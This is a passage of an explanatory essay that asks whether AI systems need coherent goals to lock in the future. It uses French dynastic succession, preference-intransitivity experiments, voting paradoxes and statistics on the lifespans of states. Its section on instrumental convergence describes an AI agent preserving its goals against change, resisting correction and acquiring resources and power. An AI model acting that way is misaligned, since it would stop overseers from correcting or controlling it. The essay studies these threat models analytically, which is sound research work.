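# How people and institutions without coherent goals entrenched arrangements for centuries, and what this shows about lock-in by AI

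## What is the question, and what do coherence and lock-in mean?

Entrenchment means making an arrangement hard to change, whether or not anyone intended it. Dynasties, churches, ideological states and constitutions have kept arrangements in place for centuries, although the people who ran them wanted different things and often changed their minds. This record is relevant to a dispute among researchers who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to fix parts of the future for far longer than any dynasty did. They disagree about whether an AI system would need a single stable goal to do it.

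Kings of France pursued opposite policies towards their Protestant subjects. Henri IV granted Protestants substantial rights in the Edict of Nantes of 1598, his grandson Louis XIV repealed the edict in 1685, and Louis XVI restored some civil rights to non-Catholics in 1787. All three came to the throne under the same rule of male primogeniture. The crown passed to the senior heir in the male line, and a king could not leave it to anyone else.

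Two French kings tried to change who would inherit the throne. In 1420 Charles VI, who suffered from mental illness, signed a treaty that made Henry V of England his heir in place of his own son. The son fought for the throne and kept it. In July 1714 Louis XIV issued an edict that allowed two sons born outside marriage to inherit. He died the next year, and in 1717 the regent for the young Louis XV revoked it with a new edict that recalled "the king's fortunate inability to dispose of the Crown". *The paradoxical framework of French royal power* (Chabrot, 2023) describes both cases. In the first, armies mattered at least as much as the rule that a king could not dispose of the Crown.

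Nobody designed this rule as a whole. The throne became hereditary during the 11th and 12th centuries and passed only through males from the 14th, according to Heraldica's *The Succession to the French throne*. The male-only part began as a family quarrel. Louis X died in 1316 and left a daughter, and his brother pushed her aside and took the crown. The brother's supporters cited custom and the weakness of women. Decades later the rule still held, and jurists who wanted to keep out the English king found a better justification for it in the Salic law, an old Frankish code with an article that barred women from inheriting family land. They read "Salic land" as "the kingdom of France". Chabrot, however, describes a national project that the first kings planned and their heirs carried on, which would imply more unity of purpose in the dynasty than its religious reversals suggest.

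### Utility functions and coherence

A utility function ranks every outcome on a single scale, so that an observer can describe an agent's choices as picking the highest-ranked outcome available. An agent's preferences are coherent if they are consistent enough for one utility function to describe them. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a university dean in 1955 has three contracts on his desk: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Suppose a candidate prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. Assigning 10 to A, 6 to B and 0 to C describes her preferences, and so would any other numbers in the same order.

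Gambles narrow the choice of numbers. The expected utility of a gamble X is the utility of each outcome o multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes:

U(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

A coin toss between A and C is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 to this candidate, so she would rather have B for certain, at 6. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the exact conditions under which such numbers exist. There are four:

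- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B in her eyes, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and the same holds for any other odds.
- Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is good enough to beat B, and another is bad enough to lose to it.

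Suppose that her preferences are circular. She prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but C to A because C pays much more. She holds A. She pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She is back where she began and $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump, and they use it to argue that such preferences are irrational.

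A candidate who sees the whole series coming can escape this version by taking the first swap and refusing the second. Gustafsson accepts this and changes the offers. The dean first proposes that she pay a small fee to keep A. If she refuses, he will offer her B, and if she refuses that too, a choice between C and A. She reasons backwards. At the last step she would take C over A, so at the step before she would take B over C, and refusing the fee therefore leads to B. She prefers A with the fee to B, so she pays to keep a contract she could have kept for free, even though she foresaw every offer.

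A person whose preferences are incomplete, like one whose preferences are circular, has no utility function. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither to the other, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. She isn't indifferent, because then the extra dollar would make her choose the egg. Her preferences are incomplete because she doesn't rank the egg and the album against each other. An exploiter might get her to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. But her preferences don't force her to make both swaps, and she is safe if she never accepts anything she ranks below an option she has already turned down.

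Thornley applies this to AI. Many writers on AI safety had held that advanced systems must become coherent because incoherent ones would keep losing things they value. Agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid those losses, so the argument fails for them, and Gustafsson assumes completeness when he argues for the other three conditions. These limits on the arguments leave open what training produces in practice.

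Much of the debate about AI concerns context-dependent values, which are a looser notion than circles or gaps. These values change with setting, role, wording or company, so no fixed ranking predicts the choices. An example is a king who favours toleration when he is with his Protestant officers and severity when he is with his bishops. Historians and psychologists have found many people like him.

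### Lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if, before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and afterward a much smaller set of possibilities has more than a trivial chance. Its examples include human extinction and a future in which independent groups set out to settle space in different directions and permanently lose the ability to coordinate.

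They worry mainly about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower part of the original range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They use the term only for cases that last at least millions of years. They argue more broadly that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make such stability feasible, which is a weaker claim than saying it is likely.

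They considered and rejected a more familiar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. This definition leaves unclear who must be unable to make the changes. If a society builds its officials, human or artificial, to dislike certain changes, it is hard to say whether those officials are unable to make the changes or merely unwilling.

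MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, has a similar objection to the term "lock-in", which suggests that change is impossible. In the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change society but never will. He also thinks it is unhelpful to define lock-in as any state that persists, because the path society takes may matter even if the resulting state doesn't last. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligent AI, its system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but it could still matter enormously which country it had been. MacAskill thinks the uncertainty-based definition is the best available, but notes that it is imprecise because nobody can say how much uncertainty is "notable". He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", by which he means effects that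 could easily have gone the other way, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is.

The French succession lasted for centuries and then ended, so it falls far short of lock-in by either standard. Historical cases like this are evidence about entrenchment and only indirectly about lock-in. The general definition of lock-in does not require an agent with a goal, and extinction would meet it even if nobody had wanted it. Whether lock-in needs a coherent agent is therefore a question of fact that the definition does not settle.

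### The dispute

One side of the dispute starts from the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists these aims as self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

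Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present goals, is the item that matters here. An agent's future actions will affect whether it gets the outcome it wants now. If its goal changes, it will use those actions to pursue something else. That would be a loss by the standard of its present goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This is true of almost any goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses the example of an agent that wants only to calculate digits of π, which would still have reason to gather resources and remove threats. If such an agent had enough power and no natural lifespan, its goal could keep shaping events indefinitely.

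The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the argument in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that drops a goal makes no error in choosing means to its ends. It pursues the goal until it drops it, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has. But keeping a goal usually does make it more likely to be achieved, and an agent may act on that even if no principle of rationality requires it to. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whose analysis *The Veto Variable* cites, still finds a bias towards preserving one's desires.

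The other side doubts that there is a goal to preserve. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes that scenarios of instrumental convergence tend to picture a single optimiser with one overriding aim. AI systems, however, learn from texts that express many different human goals and values. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes the language models of its time as setting their objectives afresh from the latest prompt, which is also why a clever prompt could get them to break their safety rules. Together, these observations form what can be called the reply from incoherence, which holds that trained models have context-dependent values, so they have no single goal to protect and will not lock in the future as the first argument predicts.

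The last step of that reply is the weak one. The goal-preservation argument, if it works, shows that a powerful agent with a stable goal is enough to produce lock-in. Showing that AI models lack such a goal rules out only that route. To conclude that lock-in won't happen, one must also assume that it requires a coherent agent, and history gives some reason to doubt that. Kings who could not agree about Protestants kept one rule of succession for more than four centuries. If inconsistent people can entrench an arrangement, inconsistency in AI models is not by itself a reason to expect no lock-in.

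One could object that although the kings disagreed about religion, nearly all of them wanted their own sons to inherit, and this one steady wish may have caused the lock-in. To test this, we have to specify who or what is supposed to have been coherent.

### Where coherence may lie, and what may last

Coherence may lie in an institution's members, the people who hold office and carry out its rules. The kings of France, as a group, had little coherence on religion but a good deal on inheritance.

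Coherence may lie in the institution's rules. Male primogeniture ranks the eligible heirs from first to last, without ties or circles, so it is as orderly as a utility function, but it covers only the succession. Rules can also conflict. In 1589 Henri IV was the heir by male descent, but custom required a king to receive a Catholic anointing, which excluded him as a Protestant. He secured the throne only after a religious war and his conversion, and was crowned in 1594.

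Coherence may also lie in the feature that lasts, here a long series of kings descended through males. To conclude that somebody was steadily aiming at that result, we need separate evidence about the members or the rules. The feature can also vary over time. MacAskill points out that a society could be locked into a narrow range of paths along which it keeps changing, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust.

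The kind of thing that lasts also matters. An office or family line can survive. Descendants of Hugh Capet, who became king in 987, held the French throne until 1792, through several branches of the family. A rule can survive, as the exclusion of women from the throne did while lawyers replaced one justification with another. A doctrine can survive, such as the belief that the king must be a Catholic. A social outcome, a fact about how people live or who gets what, can also survive. In 1357 the States-General, the assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, tried to end the nobles' exemption from taxes, and in 1789 the nobles were still resisting tax reform.

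Any of these four can persist while the others change. The Bourbon branch held the throne from 1589 to 1792, and in that time the legal position of French Protestants reversed twice. The French succession is therefore much better evidence about the persistence of a family and a rule than about the persistence of values. This is a problem for the debate about AI, because MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than the survival of any individual or regime.

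## How inconsistent were the people and bodies that kept these arrangements?

The reversals of French policy on Protestants show that successive kings wanted different things, but not that any one king was inconsistent, since kings with consistent but conflicting aims would have left the same record. Psychologists can't test dead kings, so the evidence about individuals comes from people of the last seventy years, mostly students and voters. Judging councils and courts takes less guesswork, because simple arithmetic shows how consistent members can form an inconsistent body.

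### Small gambles

The best-known experiment on circular preferences used five gambles, each of which paid a single prize or nothing. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set them out like this:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
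| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore those differences when they compared neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize. He expected the same people to choose e over a, because the difference in chance is plain there and e has the better chance. Anyone who chooses this way prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

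Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and invited back the eight who mostly chose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles and the better chance between the two extremes. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but chose e over a in 85%. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight had circular preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five.

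The students did not notice. One explained in an interview that he chose by the prize when the chances of winning were close and by the chances when they were far apart, which accurately described his choices. When asked whether this could lead him in a circle, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Because Tversky screened his participants, the experiment doesn't show how common circular preferences are. He wanted to know only whether he could produce them reliably, and even that depended on how far apart the probabilities were. Of 36 other students, 13 met his screening test with these gambles, but only 6 did when he widened the gaps.

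In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, challenged the inference from choices to preferences. They imagine an academic who meets a student three times a week, always in whichever of two proposed places is nearer to her classroom. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni centre (A), on Wednesdays beside the library (B) and on Fridays beside the coffee shop (C). Her rankings on the three days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over a term she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. By Tversky's standard her preferences are circular, although her ranking on each day is consistent.

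They therefore used a different test. Write P(x,y) for the probability that a person chooses x over y. If she has some transitive ranking at every moment, however often it changes, then for any three options

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

The academic passes the test, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, and the limit is 1. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must hold both preferences at least 80% of the time. Whenever she holds both, she must prefer A to C, so she should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If she does so only 70% of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, and no teaching timetable could explain her choices.

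Six of Tversky's eight students broke this inequality for at least one set of three gambles, but only one broke it by more than sampling error could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened Illinois undergraduates. They raised the prizes for inflation and added two sets of gambles, one with equal expected values and one with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. One student clearly failed the test on both sets of cash gambles, and nobody failed it on the gambles with non-cash prizes.

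The reanalysis makes preferences transitive at each moment, but the rankings still change over time. No fixed order of A, B and C predicts where the academic will go, but an observer who knows her timetable can predict her choices exactly, because she always minimises the walk. The same ambiguity applies to the kings. Henri IV and Louis XIV adopted opposite policies on Protestants. They may have valued different things, or both may have wanted a secure throne and faced different threats to it.

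Some circular preferences do seem to be real. People usually decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when it is a close call, and most mistakes happen in the close calls. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to separate preferences from mistakes. They count a person as preferring x to y only if, for every time limit, she chose x within the limit at least as often as y. They applied this to two earlier experiments, with 60 and 30 participants. Where the method could settle every comparison in a possible circle, the preferences were circular in 19% of cases on average in one experiment and 14% in the other. Their proof does not cover a person who jumps between a few sharply different rankings, as the academic does, though they argue that the test would still give the right result for a smoothed version of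 her.

A common pattern in their data was the reverse of Tversky's circle. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much lower chance to get the big prize back. Birnbaum (2010) also found few people whose choices fitted the kind of rule Tversky proposed. Some people therefore do have circular preferences, but they are a minority even with gambles designed to provoke them. There is better evidence that people often choose differently when they face the same choice repeatedly.

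### Political opinions

Choices over a few dollars are weak evidence about religion or government. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) measured how well one of an American's political opinions predicted the others, which he called constraint. On his scale, 0 means that knowing one opinion doesn't help you guess another. In 1958, the average link between two domestic issues, such as jobs and housing, was 0.53 among candidates for Congress and 0.23 among the public. Between a domestic and a foreign issue, it was 0.25 for the candidates and 0.11 for the public.

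Voters' opinions did not last well either. Interviewers put the same questions to the same people about two years apart, and on a typical issue only about 13 in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. In a third round of interviews, people's answers could be predicted just as well from their first answers as from their second. If people had been slowly changing their minds, their second answers should have been the better guide. Converse concluded that a core of people held fixed opinions while most of the rest answered more or less at random. This model fitted almost perfectly on the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity, where the core was less than 20% of the electorate.

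Badly written questions would also produce unsteady answers. To check this, he looked at people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that subject were much steadier, so poor wording cannot be the whole explanation.

Converse's data are much stronger evidence that followers are inconsistent than that leaders are. The ordinary voters he studied were not running anything. Kings, bishops and party officials had more in common with the candidates, who held far more coherent opinions. Converse also estimated from congressional votes that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side on an issue after two years.

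In his account, however, a few people assemble opinions into packages and others learn from them which opinions go together, so he did not think the leaders had reasoned their way to consistency. The packages can also change. By the 1960s the American temperance movement looked like a natural ally of small-town Republicans, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left. An institution that outlives several generations can therefore have leaders who each hold fairly consistent views but would agree on little with leaders from other generations.

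An organisation's followers may not even share the cause it was founded to serve. Converse doubted that hostility to slavery explained most of the early Republican vote. The American Anti-Slavery Society had enrolled 3 to 4% of adults outside the South, whereas the Republicans won 46% of the presidential vote there two years after their party began. A student who searched letters kept by old families in a small Ohio town found no mention of abolition. This evidence is thin, because any society has fewer members than sympathisers and the letters came from one town, but it does show that a party's success is a poor guide to what its supporters believe.

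### Votes that go in circles

Even three perfectly consistent people can form an inconsistent group. Suppose that a royal council has to decide whether to tolerate a religious minority, restrict it or expel it, and that the ministers rank the options as follows:

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tolerate | Restrict | Expel |
| 2 | Restrict | Expel | Tolerate |
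| 3 | Expel | Tolerate | Restrict |

The third minister thinks half-measures lead to revolt. Ministers 1 and 3 prefer toleration to restriction, ministers 1 and 2 prefer restriction to expulsion, and ministers 2 and 3 prefer expulsion to toleration, so each policy loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and the academic's rankings on her three teaching days have the same structure.

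If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of voting decides the result. Expulsion wins if the first vote is between toleration and restriction, and toleration wins if it is between restriction and expulsion. If the ministers can reopen the matter whenever they like, they may never settle it, which is one reason constitutions contain rules that stop majorities from cycling among the options.

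The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. His theorem, in its now standard form, concerns any rule that turns the rankings of individual voters into a ranking for the group. Each voter's ranking is complete and transitive and may include ties. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, but at least two, no rule meets all of these conditions:

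- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and the group ranking it produces is always complete and transitive.
- If every voter strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- How the group ranks x against y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preference between any two options always becomes the group's, whatever the others want.

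Majority voting fails the first condition, as the council shows, and absolute monarchy fails the last. If a king decides everything alone, his government's ranking is consistent as long as his own is, but his successor may replace it with a different one.

Arrow's theorem is about what a rule can guarantee, so it doesn't estimate how often real groups' preferences form a cycle. Often they don't. Majority voting would produce no cycle if all three ministers placed the options on the same scale from lenient to harsh and, between two policies on the same side of their favourite, always preferred the closer one. The third minister makes the cycle possible by ranking both extremes above the middle.

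### Judges who contradict themselves together

Groups also have to agree on facts and reasons. For example, three judges might hear a claim for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
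| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but majorities find that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it and that the defendant is not liable. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts, and philosophers call the general version the discursive dilemma. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a counterpart to Arrow's theorem for it. They showed that a procedure cannot guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on propositions connected like these if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgments, gives every member equal weight and settles every proposition by the same function of the members' views on it.

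In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group can avoid contradictions if it stops settling every question by a separate vote. The court could vote only on the contract and the breach and let those answers determine the verdict, in which case the defendant is liable. It could vote only on the verdict and offer no collective reasons. Or it could vote provisionally on everything, notice the contradiction and decide which answer to change.

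Such a procedure can produce consistent findings even when one member's views are inconsistent. Suppose judge 1 accepts that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it, but refuses out of sympathy to find the defendant liable. No judge now favours liability, but if the court votes only on the two premises, it still finds the defendant liable, and its three findings are consistent.

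The court might also take questions in order and treat its earlier answers as binding. If it finds first that the contract was valid and then that the defendant breached it, it must find the defendant liable. If it finds first that the defendant is not liable and then that the contract was valid, it must find that there was no breach. Both sets of findings are consistent, and the order of the questions determines which one the court reaches. A body that treats its past decisions as binding can entrench an early decision that most of its present members would reject.

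A body's rules and rulings may be consistent even if its members disagree with each other or contradict themselves. This weakens the premise that inconsistent bodies kept these arrangements in place. If a church or court kept an arrangement going in this way, the case is evidence that lock-in does not need coherent people, but not that it can happen without any coherence.

### Asking people which organisations are coherent

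Hardly anyone has tried to measure the coherence of whole organisations. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, ran a small survey with 14 volunteers, all of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five raters ranked all 60 by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein asked the coherence raters to consider how well they could explain an entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single fixed utility function, and how far it avoided undermining itself.

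Organisations rated as more intelligent tended to be rated as less coherent, and the same was true of living creatures and AI models. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein suspects that they understood the question in different ways. He also points out that people may see incoherence in any plan too complicated for them to follow, which would affect the ratings of a large government more than those of a small charity.

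Six people's impressions are very weak evidence about institutions, particularly when the six may not have been judging the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein proposed a useful follow-up but did not run it. It would test whether institutions that have survived longer are more coherent than others of equal intelligence. If they are, survival may depend on coherence.

### Steady on one thing

The most serious objection to the premise is that people can be inconsistent about most matters but consistent about the one they entrench. A utility function over a small set of options requires consistency only within that set, so a king with muddled views on religion, war and taxes could still have a clear ranking of possible heirs. Groups can also be consistent on a single question. The three ministers who go in circles over the religious minority may all want the king's eldest son to succeed him, in which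 case their council will not cycle on the succession.

The gambles and the survey can't test this objection, because the gambles involved small prizes that nobody had any reason to care about for years, and the survey asked about an entity's behaviour as a whole. Converse's interviews mostly support it. People who had raised a subject unprompted held steady opinions on it, and different people cared about different subjects. One man might have firm opinions on race and none on foreign aid, while his neighbour had firm opinions on foreign aid and none on race. So a population can have low average consistency even if the few people who care about a particular arrangement are very steady.

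Of the attitudes Converse measured, loyalty to a political party was the most stable over time, far more so than opinions on the policies that parties exist to pursue. If this holds more widely, people may stay attached to an institution even as its purposes change. That would help explain how a church or a dynasty could last, but such loyalty would be a poor way to preserve anyone's values.

His interviews covered only four years, though, and an arrangement that lasts for centuries has to survive the deaths of everyone who cared about it. The kings of France were inconsistent even about the succession. Charles VI and Louis XIV both tried to change who could inherit the throne. Charles's disinherited son defended the existing rule against the first attempt, and the regent for Louis XV, who was next in line after the child king, defended it against the second. Both men stood to gain from the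 rule, so neither needed to share the values of earlier kings to uphold it.

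## How long did such arrangements last, and what exactly lasted?

Hugh Capet's descendants held the French throne for about 800 years. Most premodern states lasted less than half as long, and few people now remember the ones that fell early. A list of famous dynasties and empires therefore makes such arrangements look more durable than they usually were.

### The lifespans of states

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used survival analysis to estimate how a state's risk of ending changes with age. They collected start and end dates for 324 premodern states in a database called Moros, then repeated the analysis on 291 cases from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. In both databases, the chance that a surviving state would end in the next year (the hazard rate) rose with age for about two centuries and then levelled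 off. A state that had lasted two hundred years was therefore more likely to end in the next year than a new one.

A person's risk of dying doubles roughly every six or seven years, as Washington State University noted when it announced the study, so hardly anyone lives far past 100. But a state's risk of ending stops rising, which lets a few states last much longer than the rest.

The researchers suggest that states lose resilience through environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality or institutions that drain wealth from the population, but they have not yet tested which of these matters. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett 2022) uses a simulation to show how one such process could work. Its states grow by conquest until rivals or long supply lines stop them, but their warrior class keeps growing. When the warriors in any region reach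 85% of the number that region can support, the state splits and its factions fight a civil war. All the simulated states are equally well run, so they become fragile without bad government.

The apparent safety of young states may come from gaps in the records. A state that fell within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find, and historians may classify a brief regime as a revolt. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, assumed that the true hazard rate never changes and that a state with a lifespan of t years gets into the database with probability 1 − e^(−λₚt). This is close to 0 for very brief states and close to 1 for long-lived ones. The lifespans in the database should then follow

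f(t) ∝ e^(−λₛt) × (1 − e^(−λₚt))

where λₛ is the constant hazard rate and λₚ sets how quickly the chance of inclusion rises. This curve climbs to a peak and then falls, as the recorded lifespans do. It fits the Moros data about as well as the ageing model does, and the Seshat data slightly worse. Wand did not set out to refute the ageing model, and the two disagree mainly about the first two centuries. For older states, both imply a roughly constant hazard rate, and old age is what matters for lock-in.

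*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) examined a different set of 168 empires and found that they ended at a constant rate, meaning an empire's risk of ending in any given year did not change as it aged. The empires lasted 298 years on average, and half lasted at least 210. At that rate, about six of the 168 should have passed 1,000 years, and five did. But two of the five, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India, lasted around 2,000 years. A constant rate would produce an empire that long-lived in only about one of every five sets this size, so a few empires may have been unusually durable.

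Modern regimes give a more mixed picture. In *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, Klimm (2022) used yearly scores for 193 countries between 1800 and 2018, on a scale from −10 for a full autocracy to +10 for a full democracy. Klimm estimated how likely a country was to move from each score to every other, assuming that only its present score mattered, and then simulated 100,000 regimes of each type. Half of the simulated full democracies became autocracies within 244 years, and half of the simulated full autocracies became democracies within 69. The figure for democracies is an extrapolation, because the average country's record covers only 89 years. Written constitutions have usually lasted for less time than premodern states, while many abbeys have lasted longer than those states.

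These base rates help avoid survivorship bias, which is drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted. Suppose that 1,000 kingdoms each have a 50% chance of surviving each 200-year period. About 31 of them will last 1,000 years by luck alone. A historian who studied only those 31 might notice that they all had strict rules of succession and conclude that strict rules make kingdoms last, even if the other 969 had the same rules. To show that a rule helped, the historian has to compare kingdoms that had it with similar kingdoms that did not.

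### From centuries to millions of years

With a constant hazard rate, survival works like radioactive decay. If half of all arrangements of some kind end within 200 years, half of the remainder end in the next 200, and so on. The chance of lasting t years is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/200)

A half-life of 200 years is close to the median in Ciliberti's data and corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.35% a year.

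| Years | Half-lives | Chance of lasting that long |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10,000 | 50 | about 1 in 10^15 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | about 1 in 10^1505 |

Drawing on work with two colleagues, Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that the reigns of Chinese emperors followed this pattern for more than two millennia, with a half-life of 10 years. An emperor who had reigned for 30 years was as likely to reign for another 10 as a new emperor was to reign for his first 10.

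As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the term, lock-in lasts at least about a million years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, an arrangement would need a hazard rate of about 1 in 1.4 million a year, 5,000 times lower than the rate used for the table. If AI cut the table's rate by 99%, the half-life would rise to 20,000 years, but the chance of lasting a million years would still be only about 1 in 10^15. To produce lock-in on this scale, an AI system would therefore have to remove nearly every cause of collapse, and running institutions somewhat better than people do would not be enough.

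The table assumes that every arrangement faces the same risk, so it doesn't rule this out. Suppose instead that one arrangement in a thousand has a half-life of a million years and the rest have a half-life of 200 years. The chance that a randomly chosen arrangement lasts 10,000 years is then about 1 in 1,000, and practically all the survivors at that age are of the durable kind. History is too short to identify such cases. After a thousand years, a historian can't tell an arrangement with a half-life of 10,000 years from one with a half-life of a million, because the first has a 93% chance of surviving that long and the second has a 99.9% chance.

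*Theories and Models*, a survey of theories of societal collapse, describes Nassim Taleb's view that the robustness of a human project is proportional to the time it has already lasted. In one simple version, an arrangement's yearly risk of ending is 1 divided by its age. A thousand-year-old arrangement would then have a 1 in 10 chance of reaching 10,000 years and a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a million. If it instead had a constant half-life of 200 years, its chance of reaching 10,000 years would be about 1 in 35 trillion. The result depends almost entirely on how the yearly risk changes at ages for which nobody has data. Neither large study of states found that the risk falls with age, but states may be a poor guide to rules, beliefs or machines.

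### When the name outlasts the content

Lifespans also depend on what counts as an ending. Kemp (2024) describes the dates in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* as rough markers of significant changes in a state's form, function or sovereignty. Some mark the collapse of a society, others a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. A typical lifespan of two centuries is therefore the time until a major political change, and ordinary life may have carried on through it. Kemp also left out 30 cases because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. These include Elam and Venice, which are among the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data.

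Rome is a good test because historians know so much about it. Kemp counts the change from Republic to Empire as an ending. In an article that the Bangladesh Post reprinted as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), Kemp and his colleagues ask when the eastern half of the Empire ended. It might have been in the 7th century, when it lost much of its territory to the Islamic caliphates, in 1204, when crusaders sacked Constantinople, or in 1453, when the city fell for good. They handled such disputes by running the analysis with both early and late dates. Depending on what has to stay the same, Rome's lifespan varies by a factor of four:

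| What has to stay the same | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican government | 509 BC, by tradition | 27 BC | about 480 |
| Emperors in Constantinople, until the crusaders took it | AD 330 | AD 1204 | about 870 |
| Emperors, wherever they ruled | 27 BC | AD 1453 | about 1,480 |
| A state whose people called it Roman | 509 BC | AD 1453 | about 1,960 |

In the last row, little lasted besides the name. The Roman Empire's official language changed from Latin to Greek, its emperors went from persecuting Christians to enforcing Christianity, and from the 8th century it no longer governed the city of Rome. The Empire lasted more than 1,100 years after AD 300, but within a century of that date its own laws banned sacrifices to the old gods. Someone in AD 300 who wanted to preserve the worship of those gods might have thought a strong Empire was the best protection for it.

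Long survival is ambiguous evidence of entrenchment. Tim Lenton, who worked on the Moros study, said that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do it. If so, changing their arrangements helped these societies survive in name, and the oldest institutions may have preserved less of their founders' aims than shorter-lived ones did.

How long modern regimes last also depends on what counts as the same regime. In Klimm's estimates, a full autocracy has a 97.5% chance of keeping its exact score in the following year, which gives a half-life of about 27 years. If the regime instead counts as surviving until it becomes a democracy, the figure rises to 69 years.

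It helps to specify which feature of an arrangement is meant before measuring how long that feature lasted. In Rome, rule by an emperor lasted far longer than the official religion did, so the Empire's age is a poor measure of how long its values lasted.

### Persistence that nobody organised

Rome had officials and soldiers whose job was to maintain it, but patterns of behaviour may also last for centuries with nobody in charge of them. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), examined whether the same towns were more hostile to Jews nearly 600 years later. They found 325 towns with a documented Jewish community in both periods and clear records from the plague years. In 235 of them, townspeople had attacked Jews in 1348–50.

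| | Towns with a plague-era pogrom | Towns without one |
|---|---|---|
| Had a pogrom in the 1920s | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| Average Nazi vote, May 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
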